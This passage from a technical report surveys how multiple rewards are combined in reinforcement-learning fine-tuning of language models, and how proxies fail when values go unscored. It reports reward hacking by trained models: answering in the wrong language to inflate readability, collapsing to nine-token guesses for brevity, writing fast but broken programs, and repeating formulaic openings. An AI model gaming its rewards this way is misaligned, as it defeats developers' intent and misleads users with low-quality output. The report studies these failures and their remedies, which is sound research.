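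Normalizing within each group can also let a meaningless difference cancel out a real one. Take four responses with helpfulness scores of 0.15, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.85 and harmlessness scores of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49. After normalization, helpfulness becomes about −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4, and harmlessness becomes about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The sums are about 0, −0.2, 0.2 and 0. The most helpful response gets almost no encouragement because its harmlessness score is 0.01 below average. Under ordinary GRPO, that 0.01 would hardly matter.

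A developer can avoid this by estimating each reward's standard deviation once, on separate data, and always dividing by that number. In a translation test, this worked almost as well as MO-GRPO. But typical scores differ between kinds of text, such as news and social media posts, so one fixed number may not suit them all.

### A readability score that rewarded the wrong language

Ichihara and colleagues also saw a more dramatic failure when they trained language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward was BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality, and the other measured readability. On the test texts, readability scores varied two to three and a half times as much as BLEURT scores.

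GRPO raised the average readability of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's translations from 0.67 to 0.90, but lowered their BLEURT score from 0.65 to 0.60. The model avoided difficult Japanese words by not writing in Japanese, and one of its English outputs scored 0.99 for readability. MO-GRPO raised readability only to 0.69, but it also raised BLEURT to 0.66. GPT-4o mini, which was not used in training, compared each trained model's translations with the starting model's. It preferred the MO-GRPO model's translations 69% of the time and the GRPO model's 36% of the time.

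The same thing happened in Chinese, where the share of outputs in another language rose from 15% to 69% with GRPO and fell to 6% with MO-GRPO. GRPO failed because the readability score was high for text in the wrong language and GRPO gave that score too much influence. Fixing either problem helped. When the researchers added a large penalty for text in the wrong language, only 1.2% of GRPO's outputs were not in Chinese. GPT-4o mini then preferred GRPO's translations 71.5% of the time, against 74.0% for MO-GRPO, so normalization made little difference once the score was fixed.

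### Different rewards with identical advantages

Adding rewards before normalizing them also discards information. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) give the example of two responses, each scored 0 or 1 on two rewards. If the totals are 0 and 1, GRPO gives the responses advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. It gives the same advantages if the totals are 0 and 2, or 1 and 2, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. So when one response meets neither objective, the other gets the same advantage whether it meets one objective or both.

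GDPO, which Liu and colleagues developed at NVIDIA, normalizes each reward separately, as MO-GRPO does, and then rescales the advantages across the whole training batch. Totals of 0 and 2 now give advantages of −1.41 and 1.41. Liu and colleagues argue that GDPO also gives different advantages to responses that have equal totals but meet different objectives. This can fail, for example, when two responses are correct but long and a third is short but wrong. The normalized rewards for correctness and length are then exact opposites, so with equal weights they cancel.

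GDPO raised the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 32.8% on a test of calling software tools correctly, compared with 30.2% for GRPO. The model trained with GDPO also produced the required format more often (80.7% against 76.3%). One reward in this test ranged from −3 to 3 and the other from 0 to 1, so some of the gain may come from balancing their influence rather than from preserving finer distinctions. Omitting the division by the standard deviation is a simpler way to preserve the size of the gap, but the model trained that way never produced the required format.

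### When a higher total means a worse objective

Unequal influence can do more than slow an objective's progress. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derive a condition under which training makes an objective worse. For a small update,

change in objective m ≈ η × average of Cov(rₘ, s)

where s is the combined score and η is the size of the update. The covariance is over the policy's responses to one prompt, and the average is over prompts. Wang and colleagues used the same relation to forecast changes in features such as length, with a single reward in place of the combined score. An objective improves if responses with a higher combined score also tend to score higher on that objective, and it declines if they tend to score lower.

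For a weighted sum, the covariance splits into two parts:

Cov(rₘ, s) = wₘσₘ² + sum over the other objectives of wⱼ Cov(rₘ, rⱼ)

A reward's own variance never lowers its covariance with the weighted sum, so an objective declines only if negative covariance with the other rewards outweighs that variance. Suppose two equally weighted rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 3 and a correlation of −0.5. Leaving out the common weight, the covariance with the sum is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 for the first reward and 9 − 1.5 = 7.5 for the second, so the first gets worse. After standardization, both covariances are 0.5, and both rewards improve at first. Standardization always prevents an initial decline with two equally weighted rewards, but not always with three. If one reward has a correlation of −0.6 with each of the other two, its covariance with the standardized sum is 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2, so it still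 declines at first.

Lu and Jiang illustrate the law with a policy that chooses between two responses, one good and one bad for some objective. If p is the probability of the bad response, then

Cov(rₘ, s) = p(1 − p) × (r_good − r_bad) × (s_good − s_bad)

If the bad response has the higher combined score, the covariance is negative, and every update adds η(s_bad − s_good) to the bad response's log-odds. For example, if a careful math solution scores 1 for accuracy and 0 for both clarity and conciseness, and a short wrong answer scores 0 for accuracy and 1 for the other two, then with equal weights their combined scores are 1/3 and 2/3. At η = 1, a policy that starts out giving the wrong answer 10% of the time gives it 76% of the time after ten updates and 99% after twenty, and its average combined score rises throughout.

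### Nine combining rules on the same problems

More sophisticated rules might avoid such declines, so Lu and Jiang tested nine established ones. Five work on the rewards, including a fixed weighted sum, a constrained method and a rule that changes the weights during training. The other four compute a gradient for each objective and then combine the gradients.

The main experiments used math problems and three rewards, each 0 or 1. A response earned the accuracy reward if its final answer matched the known one. It earned the clarity reward if it marked its final answer and showed signs of step-by-step structure, such as numbered items or the words "first" and "then". It earned the conciseness reward if it was shorter than the average response so far in training.

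Lu and Jiang define interference as one objective falling from its peak by more than 15% of its range while another improves. They tested the nine rules and a new one of their own on three small models, and found interference in 19 of the 30 runs. Accuracy was the objective that fell each time. Eighteen of the 19 cases occurred on two versions of Qwen2.5, and the other on Qwen3-1.7B, where only the fixed weighted sum caused interference. Larger models showed a similar contrast, with accuracy falling from 0.67 to 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B and rising from 0.31 to 0.80 on Qwen3-8B.

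The starting model therefore mattered more than the rule for combining rewards. Lu and Jiang's mathematical explanation is that training can stall at solutions that favor the easy objectives if the starting model rarely writes the best response, or if the updates for different tokens cancel out. This remains a hypothesis because calculating the quantities needed to test it would take too much computation for modern language models.

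Reinforcement learning is often unstable even with one reward, which explains less than half of the decline in accuracy under combined rewards. When Lu and Jiang trained a Qwen2.5 model on accuracy alone, accuracy fell by 0.059 from its peak and finished at 0.535. With the weighted sum of all three rewards, it fell by 0.141 and finished at 0.359. Responses averaged 505 tokens in the first case and 113 in the second. The design of the conciseness reward probably contributed, because a limit based on past responses keeps favoring shorter answers however short they have become. Training on conciseness alone ended in two-token responses, none of them correct.

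Covariance explained some declines but not others. In an instruction-following test, the helpfulness reward fell slightly, and its covariance with the total was negative on 42% of prompts. But accuracy in the math test fell from a peak of 0.50 to 0.36, although its covariance was negative on fewer than 1% of prompts. Lu and Jiang point out that the law describes a single small update. It also treats each prompt's responses separately, whereas real updates change parameters that all prompts share. A negative covariance is therefore a useful warning, but an objective can still decline when its covariance is positive.

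The paper's own rule, COVER, tracks the covariance between each reward and the size of the update a response receives. When the running average of this covariance for an objective drops below a target, COVER raises that objective's weight. Otherwise, it leaves the weights unchanged. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-1.5B with different targets for the accuracy objective.

| Target for accuracy | Final share of weight on accuracy | Final accuracy | Fall from peak | Conciseness | Tokens per response |
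|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (weighted sum) | 33% | 0.358 | 0.149 | 0.959 | 116 |
| 0.15 | 38% | 0.351 | 0.165 | 0.979 | 106 |
| 0.20 | 46% | 0.389 | 0.128 | 0.946 | 118 |
| 0.30 | 61% | 0.383 | 0.117 | 0.863 | 142 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 0.435 | 0.101 | 0.859 | 189 |

The highest accuracy target worked best, but accuracy never reached it, so COVER raised accuracy's weight at every step. This makes it hard to separate the benefit of monitoring from the benefit of giving accuracy more weight. On the instruction-following test, Lu and Jiang compared COVER with a version whose weights were fixed at COVER's averages. COVER scored higher on following instructions (0.714 against 0.676) but lower on helpfulness (0.729 against 0.764), so varying the weights over time shifted the trade-off between the two objectives without improving both.

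COVER helped most when an objective declined slowly. In a programming test, the share of correct programs fell by 0.090 with COVER instead of 0.141, though with some loss of conciseness. COVER failed in a summarization run where coverage of the reference summary fell by nearly half within ten steps, before the weight had risen much. On Qwen2.5-7B, only the lowest target tested, 0.10, reliably reduced the fall and finished above the weighted sum.

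### Why the easier reward tends to win

A reward for accuracy is usually much harder to earn than one for clarity or conciseness. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo et al., 2026) shows why this matters, using a model with a primary reward, such as correctness, and an auxiliary one, such as brevity, each either 0 or 1. The policy can write a quick guess, a careful solution or a response that earns neither reward. The guess is always short and is correct with probability g. The careful solution is both short and correct with probability g. Otherwise it is long and is correct with probability h.

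Suppose g is 0.1 and h is 0.9. The guess scores 1 for brevity and an average of 0.1 for correctness, for a total of 1.10. The careful solution is correct 91% of the time and short 10% of the time, for a total of 1.01. In general, the guess scores higher by (1 − g)(1 − h) times the value of one reward, so it has the advantage whenever careful solutions sometimes fail and guesses are sometimes wrong.

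Li and colleagues prove that GRPO's average updates eventually make the policy guess every time, whatever its starting probabilities. The proof covers every symmetric rule (one that treats the two rewards alike) under which earning one reward counts for more than earning none, and earning both counts for at least as much as earning one. In one calculation, the policy started with 45% careful solutions and 5% guesses. Careful solutions became more common at first because they were replacing useless responses, but then guesses took over.

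The takeover can be extremely slow when the guess has only a small lead. In one example it took a million updates, far more than any real training run uses. The theorem is therefore most relevant to difficult tasks, where careful solutions often fail. It does not cover MO-GRPO, which in this model can settle on either behavior.

A plain sum values brevity as highly as correctness, so training arguably did only what the developer asked. If correctness deserves 90% of the weight, the developer can write that into the formula, which makes the careful solution worth 0.83 and the guess only 0.19. With GRPO, however, this can fail on hard prompts, because the weights have no effect unless the group contains a correct response. If none of four responses is correct and one is short, a brevity weight of 0.1 gives rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 0.1. GRPO turns these into advantages of −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and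 1.73, the same as with a weight of 1.

To test this on real models, Li and colleagues rewarded them for answering hard math problems correctly and for keeping responses under 200 tokens. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B. Pass@4 is the share of problems solved in at least one of four attempts.

| Training reward | Pass@4 | Tokens per response | Responses both correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|
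| Before training | 0.076 | 497 | 0.3% |
| Correctness alone | 0.634 | 310 | 11.8% |
| Sum | 0.220 | 9 | 20.7% |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 20.0% |
| Constrained method | 0.222 | 9 | 20.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.217 | 9 | 20.2% |
| Credit only for meeting both | 0.219 | 9 | 20.5% |
| Gated reward | 0.581 | 175 | 33.2% |

Every method that included brevity, except the gated reward, led the model to write a bare answer of about nine tokens. The constrained method, adapted from Moskovitz and colleagues, did no better than the plain sum. Giving credit only when a response was both correct and short failed too, probably because a lucky guess earned full credit while a correct solution of 250 tokens earned nothing.

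A second test rewarded negative final answers, a deliberately absurd objective because only about 5% of the problems had one. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, Qwen3-4B kept a pass@4 of 0.616, but the smaller Qwen3-1.7B fell to 0.040 and made nearly all its answers negative. Lower weights on the absurd reward delayed the smaller model's collapse but didn't prevent it. Weights that a developer tuned on one model could therefore fail on another.

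In a programming experiment, the researchers gave one reward to programs that passed all their tests and another to programs that ran quickly. When they simply added the two rewards, Qwen3-1.7B's pass@4 fell to 0.096, compared with 0.325 when they rewarded only correctness, because the model wrote fast programs that didn't work. When the speed requirement was too strict for any correct program to meet, pass@4 fell to zero, and nearly all the programs exited immediately.

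Liu and colleagues had encountered the same problem with less extreme rewards. They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model to solve math problems in at most 4,000 tokens. With the correctness reward's weight at 1, lowering the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.5 hardly changed how often responses exceeded the limit, but lowering it to 0.25 made a clear difference.

### Making one reward depend on another

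The gated reward in the table comes from a method called Trust-Anchored Gating, or TAG. It gives credit for the auxiliary reward only when the response earns the primary one:

R = r_primary × (1 + λ × r_auxiliary) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0 whether it is short or long, a correct long answer earns 0.5, and a correct short answer earns 1. A short wrong answer therefore never gets a positive advantage. Li and colleagues prove that, in their two-reward model, GRPO's average updates now lead to the careful solution from any starting point and for any positive λ, as long as careful solutions sometimes produce a correct long answer.

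On Qwen3-4B, gating lowered pass@4 by about five points and made responses 44% shorter compared with training on correctness alone. It also produced more answers that were both correct and short than any other method, including rules that rewarded brevity directly. In the programming tests, gating kept pass@4 close to or above that of training on correctness alone.

Liu and colleagues use almost the same method, which they call a conditioned reward, adding the length reward to the correctness reward only for correct responses. The possible totals are 0, 1 and 2, twice those of TAG with λ = 1, so the two are equivalent under GRPO. The results differ when each reward is normalized separately, as in GDPO. The table shows how the DeepSeek-R1 model performed on AIME competition problems.

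| Training | Correct answers | Responses over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, ordinary length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, conditioned | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, ordinary length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, conditioned | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Conditioning recovered accuracy by relaxing the pressure on length, and the model trained with both conditioning and GDPO did better than the starting model on accuracy and length. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so differences of a few points are uncertain. On the larger MATH benchmark, GDPO reached 93.9% accuracy with or without conditioning. Conditioning may be more useful because it made the weights begin to work as intended, so that lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of long responses.

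Gating requires choosing which reward comes first, and TAG includes a way to do this automatically. It briefly trains the starting model on each reward alone and measures how far the policy moves, in KL divergence per token. The reward that moves the policy least becomes the primary one, called the anchor. The reasoning is that learning a shortcut, such as always giving a bare answer, moves the policy far because the shortcut is very unlike the starting model's usual behavior. In the math tests on Qwen models, training on the auxiliary reward moved the policy 2.8 to 23 times as far as training on correctness, so the method picked correctness in every setting.

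This method is clever, but it measures how much behavior changes, not whether the change is good. A reward model whose scores were mostly noise would give the policy little consistent direction, so it might move the policy least and become the anchor. A valuable objective could also fail to become the anchor because it requires a large change, such as teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests it has always answered. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small change does not guarantee agreement with the true objective.

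The main limitation of gating is that it needs one primary objective, which many alignment problems lack. If helpfulness is the anchor and harmlessness the auxiliary reward, then with λ = 1 a helpful but harmful answer earns 0.5 and a refusal earns 0. If harmlessness is the anchor, a refusal always earns 0.5, while an attempt to help earns 1 if it is safe and successful and 0 if it is harmful. Refusing then earns more on average whenever more than half of the attempts are harmful, and λ sets that threshold. Favoring refusal in this way may be sensible for dangerous requests, but the developer has to choose it. Li and colleagues leave cases with several primary objectives, or none, to future work. Their proofs also cover only two rewards that are either 0 or 1, although gating still limited the damage in an experiment with three rewards.

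### Exact rewards and learned ones

In the math tests by Li and colleagues, a program scored answers by comparing them with known solutions and counting tokens. These scores contained no errors, so more accurate scoring could not have prevented the collapse. Better reward models are therefore not sufficient for training on several objectives, and collecting more human judgments will not fix every failure.

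Training on each reward separately can help locate the fault. If a model gets better at math when trained on accuracy alone but worse when conciseness is added, the combination caused the loss in accuracy. If training on one reward alone produces bad responses, that reward is unsafe to maximize without something to limit it. Lu and Jiang's conciseness reward has this problem, even though it measures length perfectly. An exact score can still be a poor proxy for the quality a developer wants. Their helpfulness reward, which counts words up to a limit, is another example.

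These studies provide much less evidence about learned rewards. Lu and Jiang avoided learned preference models and model judges because errors in these models would add noise. Their one exception was a toxicity classifier used as a harmlessness reward, but the model already scored 0.999 on it before training, so there was almost nothing to improve or lose.

In their one test with a reward model trained on preferences, Ichihara and colleagues combined it with a reward for staying close to the length of a reference answer, because preference-trained reward models often favor long responses. On a Qwen model, GRPO raised the preference score from 5.55 to 5.81 while the length score fell from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO left both scores almost unchanged, at 5.51 and 0.44. They consider this the right outcome for two conflicting rewards, but they had no independent measure of quality, so the result could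 also mean that normalization prevented useful learning.

In theory, errors in learned scores should make several of these problems worse. As in the best-of-16 illustration, noise can give a less reliable score more influence in a plain sum. A consistent flaw can also make the reward for a hard objective easy to earn. If an honesty reward model scores any confident statement highly, a policy can earn that reward far more easily by sounding confident than by being right.

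Gating offers some protection against random errors. Suppose the exact checker in the earlier example is replaced by a learned one that accepts all correct answers and a share q of wrong ones. With λ = 1, the guess earns an average of 0.1 + 0.9q and the careful solution earns 0.505 + 0.045q, so careful solutions earn more until the checker accepts about 47% of wrong answers. A systematic flaw is more dangerous. If the checker accepts almost any short answer in a confident tone, a policy that learns the tone will earn close to 1 for guessing, while careful solutions still earn about 0.5.

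## Values that have no reward model

A combining rule can only weigh the scores it receives, and many things people want from an assistant have no score. Sometimes nobody thought to list the value. A team that trains a counseling assistant to be helpful and safe might not consider variety until most of the assistant's replies begin with the same word. Sometimes the developer lists the value but has too few judgments to train a usable reward model, as with advice on an obscure area of law. And sometimes the developer scores something easier to measure instead, such as by using a toxicity classifier in place of a harmlessness model.

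*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares such gaps to those in contracts. Contracts are incomplete because nobody can foresee every circumstance, drafting is expensive, and courts cannot verify some terms. Reward functions are incomplete for similar reasons. Designers overlook things, engineering takes effort, and current techniques cannot learn some qualities. The paper concludes that omissions are routine and largely unavoidable.

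Training can still change a value that has no reward model. The covariance formula given earlier applies whether or not anyone measures the value. Correctness often rises along with helpfulness, so training for helpfulness may bring some improvement in correctness without a separate reward model. Brevity will probably decline if annotators prefer long answers.

### When optimizing part of what people want makes things worse

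Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when omitting attributes from an objective must eventually do serious damage. They describe the world by L attributes, and a person's utility U rises with every one of them. Possible states s satisfy a constraint, C(s) ≤ 0. C also rises with every attribute, so when C(s) = 0, more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives a machine a proxy objective that depends on only some of the attributes, and the machine raises it as far as the constraint allows.

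The first theorem in "Consequences of Misaligned AI" covers cases where the machine settles on a final state. Every attribute omitted from the proxy then ends up at its minimum, because otherwise the machine could reduce it further and use the freed resources to raise the proxy.

This does little harm if the minimum is tolerable. The main theorem concerns the set of possible states with utility of at least u. Suppose this set is compact for every u, meaning that it includes its boundary and no attribute can grow or shrink without limit inside it. Then optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any level we choose, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the set is not compact for some u, the machine can maximize some proxy while utility keeps returning to at least u.

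The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy value, m, among those with utility of at least u. From that state, the machine can reduce an omitted attribute and use the freed resources to raise the proxy above m. Every state with a proxy value above m has utility below u, so continued optimization must eventually bring utility below u.

Diminishing returns are the usual reason the theorem applies. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as

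(increase in U per unit of the attribute) / (increase in C per unit of the attribute)

which is the utility gained for each unit of the shared resource. It is enough that every sensitivity falls toward zero as its attribute grows, that U and C are sums of separate terms for each attribute, and that another unit of any attribute always uses at least some fixed amount of the resource.

In an example made up for this report, two attributes, x and y, share a budget of 10. True utility is ln x + ln y, but the proxy is only ln x.

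| State (x, y) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 9) | 0.00 | 2.20 |
| (5, 5) | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| (9, 1) | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| (9.9, 0.1) | 2.29 | −0.01 |
| (9.99, 0.01) | 2.30 | −2.30 |

Starting from (1, 9), optimizing the proxy helps at first because x is scarce. After (5, 5) it does harm, and the harm grows quickly. Going from (9, 1) to (9.99, 0.01) raises the proxy by 0.10 and lowers true utility by 4.50. If y could not fall below 1, utility would not drop below 2.20 on this path. This is why the theorem requires an omitted attribute that can fall far enough.

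Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall in a model of a content feed with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Whichever two attributes they put in the proxy, utility eventually fell below its starting level.

### Which conditions hold for language models

The assumption of a shared resource fits language models least well. Training can make an answer more honest and more polite at the same time. A value unrelated to the scores stays about the same rather than falling.

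Some objectives do conflict, though. A response cannot both refuse a request and fully answer it, and a 200-word reply has no room for every caveat. Such conflicts may appear only late in training, because a rambling answer can become clearer and more accurate at the same time. Once there is nothing unnecessary left to cut, adding a caveat means removing something useful.

The theorem also assumes that the machine optimizes the proxy completely, while real training stops. If values and scores are normally distributed, an omitted value changes by about

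√(2 × KL) × its correlation with the combined score

in standard deviations. With a KL divergence of 8 and a correlation of −0.3, it falls by 1.2 standard deviations. Doubling the decline would take four times the KL divergence. That is a serious loss but not an unlimited one. How much it matters depends on the value, since a monotonous reply is merely dull, while bad advice about medication could kill someone.

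One remedy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell is to hold the omitted attributes fixed. If they stay at their starting levels, and the proxy measures true utility at those levels, every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. In the budget example, a machine that started at (1, 5) could use the spare budget to raise x to 5, but no further.

A KL penalty is only loosely similar. It discourages good and bad changes alike and doesn't hold any particular quality fixed. As the earlier one-in-a-million example showed, it also does little to stop a very rare kind of response, such as dangerous advice, from becoming fairly common. Its main advantage is that the developer doesn't need to know what the objective left out, but it can preserve only qualities that the starting model already has.

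Leaving things as they were can also be the wrong aim. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a robot that earns a reward for each box it moves and knocks over a vase in its path. A human mover would walk around the vase, because people understand that a job comes with unstated terms. But if the boxes held equipment that trauma patients urgently needed, the mover should let the vase break. The robot doesn't know the norms that distinguish the two situations. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about such norms, so a KL penalty would preserve more of value in the model than in the robot.

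Making the objective more complete may not be practical for very capable systems. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers a machine that knows its environment and picks whatever plan leads to the highest-scoring outcome. Under the paper's conditions, the designer would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about their preferences to make the objective safe, even if it were learned from human comparisons. Random behavior is safe in this model because doing great damage takes skill. Limiting the machine's capability by the right amount therefore avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results, much as early stopping does in RLHF. These conditions are far from ordinary chat training, where a reward model scores one reply at a time, and closer to training an agent with rewards for long-term results.

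### Revising the objective during training

The other remedy is to update the proxy over time. In the budget example, a person could start at (1, 9) with ln x as the proxy and check the results now and then. If they found the machine at (7, 3), another unit of y would be worth about 1/3 and another unit of x about 1/7, so they should switch the proxy to ln y.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this brings steady improvement if the proxy always contains the most sensitive attributes, the checks are frequent enough and the machine wastes no resources. If it can waste resources, it might give up a large amount of y for a tiny gain in x, and the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch it off immediately. If the two remedies are combined so that only the most and least sensitive attributes can change in each round, the process converges to the best possible state.

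The person still has to know how much every attribute currently matters, including those the proxy leaves out. Updating therefore suits values that people overlook in advance but recognize when something goes wrong.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tried something similar in mental health care. They trained a counseling model against a reward model built from about 30,000 samples of clinical psychologists' preferences. Every five training steps, a second language model read 32 recent replies and looked for bad habits that the reward model seemed to favor. It could add one penalty each time, and a judge model then checked every reply against the current list:

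training reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties that apply

Without the penalties, the policy's score on MindEval, a benchmark of mental health conversations, peaked at 3.69 and averaged 3.39 over the last quarter of training. It fell while the reward model's score kept rising, even though the training loss included a KL term. With the penalties, the MindEval score peaked at 3.92 and averaged 3.84 near the end.

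Without penalties, the score for natural, non-formulaic replies fell the most, from 3.29 to 2.52. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. One such reply is harmless, and a reward model that scores each reply separately cannot detect repetition across them. In a parallel experiment on creative writing, almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic".

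Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model once, adding about 15,000 pairs that targeted the habits they had found, but the new policy also overoptimized, mostly through different habits. The two reward models had almost identical test accuracy, 78.5% and 78.6%. Including the policy's earlier replies from the conversation in the reward model's input did not prevent the decline either.

Evolving penalties are a promising way to catch unlisted values, but they apply only after a habit has appeared in the sampled replies. They also depend on a language model to identify which habits are bad. Some of the same researchers helped create MindEval, so a test by another group would be useful.

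### Why data run short

General preference data are plentiful. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) mentions collections of 700,000 and 2.4 million comparisons. For specialized values, even a few thousand comparisons may be hard to get.

One reason some values have no reward model is the expert time needed to label the data. *ProMedical* (2026) relied on ten licensed physicians for its benchmark, each with at least five years of clinical practice, and called in another senior physician to settle disagreements. Gao and colleagues' reward models needed about 2,000 comparisons to do much better than guessing. If a careful medical comparison takes ten minutes, that many would take more than 330 hours. *GFRIEND* (2025) used 3,000 medical preference pairs to simulate reward modeling in a field where data are scarce.

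Ratings of separate attributes are also expensive. HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings for qualities such as correctness and verbosity, has only 20,000 samples because its creators checked the work thoroughly. UltraFeedback has 240,000 samples, but GPT models supplied the ratings. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* argues that the human ratings are better, since a small Gemma reward model scored 55.8 on RewardBench after training on them and 50.6 after training on UltraFeedback. But in the paper's own results, the larger Mistral 7B scored 66.0 with the human ratings and 76.3 with UltraFeedback, so quantity can make up for lower quality, at least on this benchmark.

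Some events rarely show up in ordinary data. If one conversation in 10,000 involves a particular kind of emergency, a developer needs about 20 million conversations to find 2,000 examples. The developer can write artificial examples instead, but these cover only the emergencies that someone imagined.

Other effects appear too late for an annotator to see. A reply that comforts a client today may encourage months of avoidance. *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 reward models and model judges on 118 courses of cognitive behavioral therapy, each six sessions long. The models had to prefer the counselor's original response to responses with subtle faults. They chose correctly in 65% to 86% of pairs, but ranked the original above four faulty responses only 40% to 73% of the time. The models detected judgmental or dismissive replies more easily than ones that could worsen a client's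 problems or take away their hope. The test's labels describe the text of a response, not what later happened to the client, so even a perfect score would leave the late effects unmeasured.

Small languages and communities have few people who can judge responses. The collection of 2.4 million comparisons focuses on English and Chinese. A reward model trained on it might penalize an indirect refusal that other communities consider ordinary politeness, and a community of a few thousand speakers would struggle to supply enough corrections. Disagreement among annotators can also leave a value without usable labels.

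### Legal reward models from 100 questions

In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (September 2026), Franzone, Noël and colleagues show how much can be built from a small amount of expert work. They began with 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, each with a supporting passage and a reference answer. For each question they assembled six sets of documents, three with the supporting passage and three without. Four language models then answered the question from each set, producing 2,400 responses in total.

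A judge model labeled each response. If the documents contained the answer, the criteria for the better response were, in order of priority, attempting an answer, staying faithful to the documents, getting the law right and leaving out nothing essential. If the documents did not contain the answer, the better response was the one that declined to answer. This produced 1,220 pairs, 940 of them for training.

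The researchers fine-tuned language models on such pairs and scored each response by the average log-probability that a model gave to its words. The table shows pairwise accuracy on legal questions.

| Training data | Gemma 2 2B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8% | 59.3% |
| General pairs | 66.4% | 67.6% |
| Legal pairs | 63.6% | 61.9% |
| General and legal pairs | 65.7% | 66.0% |
| Legal pairs, balanced for length | 81.1% | 81.8% |
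| General pairs and balanced legal pairs | 81.4% | 84.9% |

The general pairs, 1,600 examples of answering from supplied documents on other subjects, helped more than the original legal pairs. In the legal pairs, refusals were usually much shorter than answers, so the two could be told apart by length. When the researchers rewrote responses to have similar lengths, accuracy rose by about 20 points. The test pairs appear to include rewritten refusals too, so some of this gain may come from recognizing their style.

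Tests on American law suggest that the models learned something more general. On yes-or-no questions about housing statutes, training raised Ministral's accuracy from 54.2% to 70.4%, though the untrained model had answered "yes" to nearly everything. On bar exam questions, its accuracy rose only from 56.4% to 60.7%, well within the margin of error, and two Qwen models gained little on either test. The models' reliance on supplied documents seems to carry over to another country's law more easily than their legal reasoning does.

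Lawyers did not check the labels. When the pairs were rebuilt from three other judge models' labels, 91.7% kept the same preferred response, but the judge models may all make the same legal errors. Franzone and colleagues also did not test whether the trained models write better legal answers.

### Borrowing from plentiful comparisons

A developer with few ratings for a value can also borrow from general comparisons. The method in *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, called SMORM, builds on a shared network, as ArmoRM does, but trains that network together with two output layers, one for an overall score and one for attribute scores. Training minimizes

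Bradley–Terry loss on comparisons + squared error on attribute ratings

so both kinds of data shape the shared network. The comparisons and the ratings can come from different prompts and responses.

The argument for it has two parts. Extra data about a related task give more information about the shared network, so both outputs should become more accurate. And under certain assumptions, a high overall score guarantees a minimum average attribute score:

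average attribute score ≥ c × overall score − ε

Here c and ε are constants that depend on the data. The key assumption is that the attributes, taken together, tend to rise with overall preference. This is reasonable for correctness and coherence, but it could fail for honesty if annotators prefer flattery to unwelcome facts. The borrowed comparisons might then make the honesty score worse. The guarantee also covers only the average, so one attribute can be low if others are high.

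Joint training on 40,000 comparisons and HelpSteer2's 20,000 ratings raised the RewardBench score of Mistral 7B's attribute output from 66.0 to 79.9, and its score on the safety part rose from 54.3 to 83.6. A version with 8 billion parameters matched ArmoRM, which had learned its attributes from 585,400 samples. But with the larger datasets, Mistral's score on difficult chat prompts fell from 65.1 to 61.0.

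The overall score also improved on unfamiliar data. With 400,000 training comparisons, a Gemma model's accuracy rose from 73.4% to 83.2% on HHH-Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and from 71.2% to 73.4% on MT-Bench. With 40,000 comparisons, it rose from 70.3% to 77.4% on HHH-Alignment and from 69.1% to 73.0% on MT-Bench.

The researchers then trained policies on prompts from a different source than the reward models' data. They used PPO without a KL penalty and measured quality with a larger "gold" reward model. They also tried best-of-n selection with up to 405 responses per prompt. With small Gemma reward models, joint training kept quality rising in both tests, while two earlier methods against reward hacking each failed one. Averaging separately trained comparison and attribute models worked under PPO, but in best-of-n it did worse than the comparison model alone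 because the attribute model was weak. With Mistral 7B, ordinary reward models did not clearly lead to overoptimization either, though joint training still gave better results.

This is good evidence that plentiful comparisons can strengthen a weak attribute model. It is weaker evidence that they can improve the model of a particular neglected value, because the gold model gives a single overall score. Borrowing also requires at least some ratings of that value.

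### Stand-in scores

When even those ratings are missing, developers often use a proxy. A toxicity classifier, for example, detects hostile language, which is related to harm but not the same. Suppose that out of 100 responses to dangerous requests, 20 are rude and harmful, 40 are polite and harmful, and 40 are polite refusals. If training against the classifier removes the rude responses, the harmful share falls from 60% to 50%. After that, the classifier gives every response the same score. A helpfulness reward that favors detailed answers over refusals can then raise the harmful share toward 100% without changing the classifier's scores.

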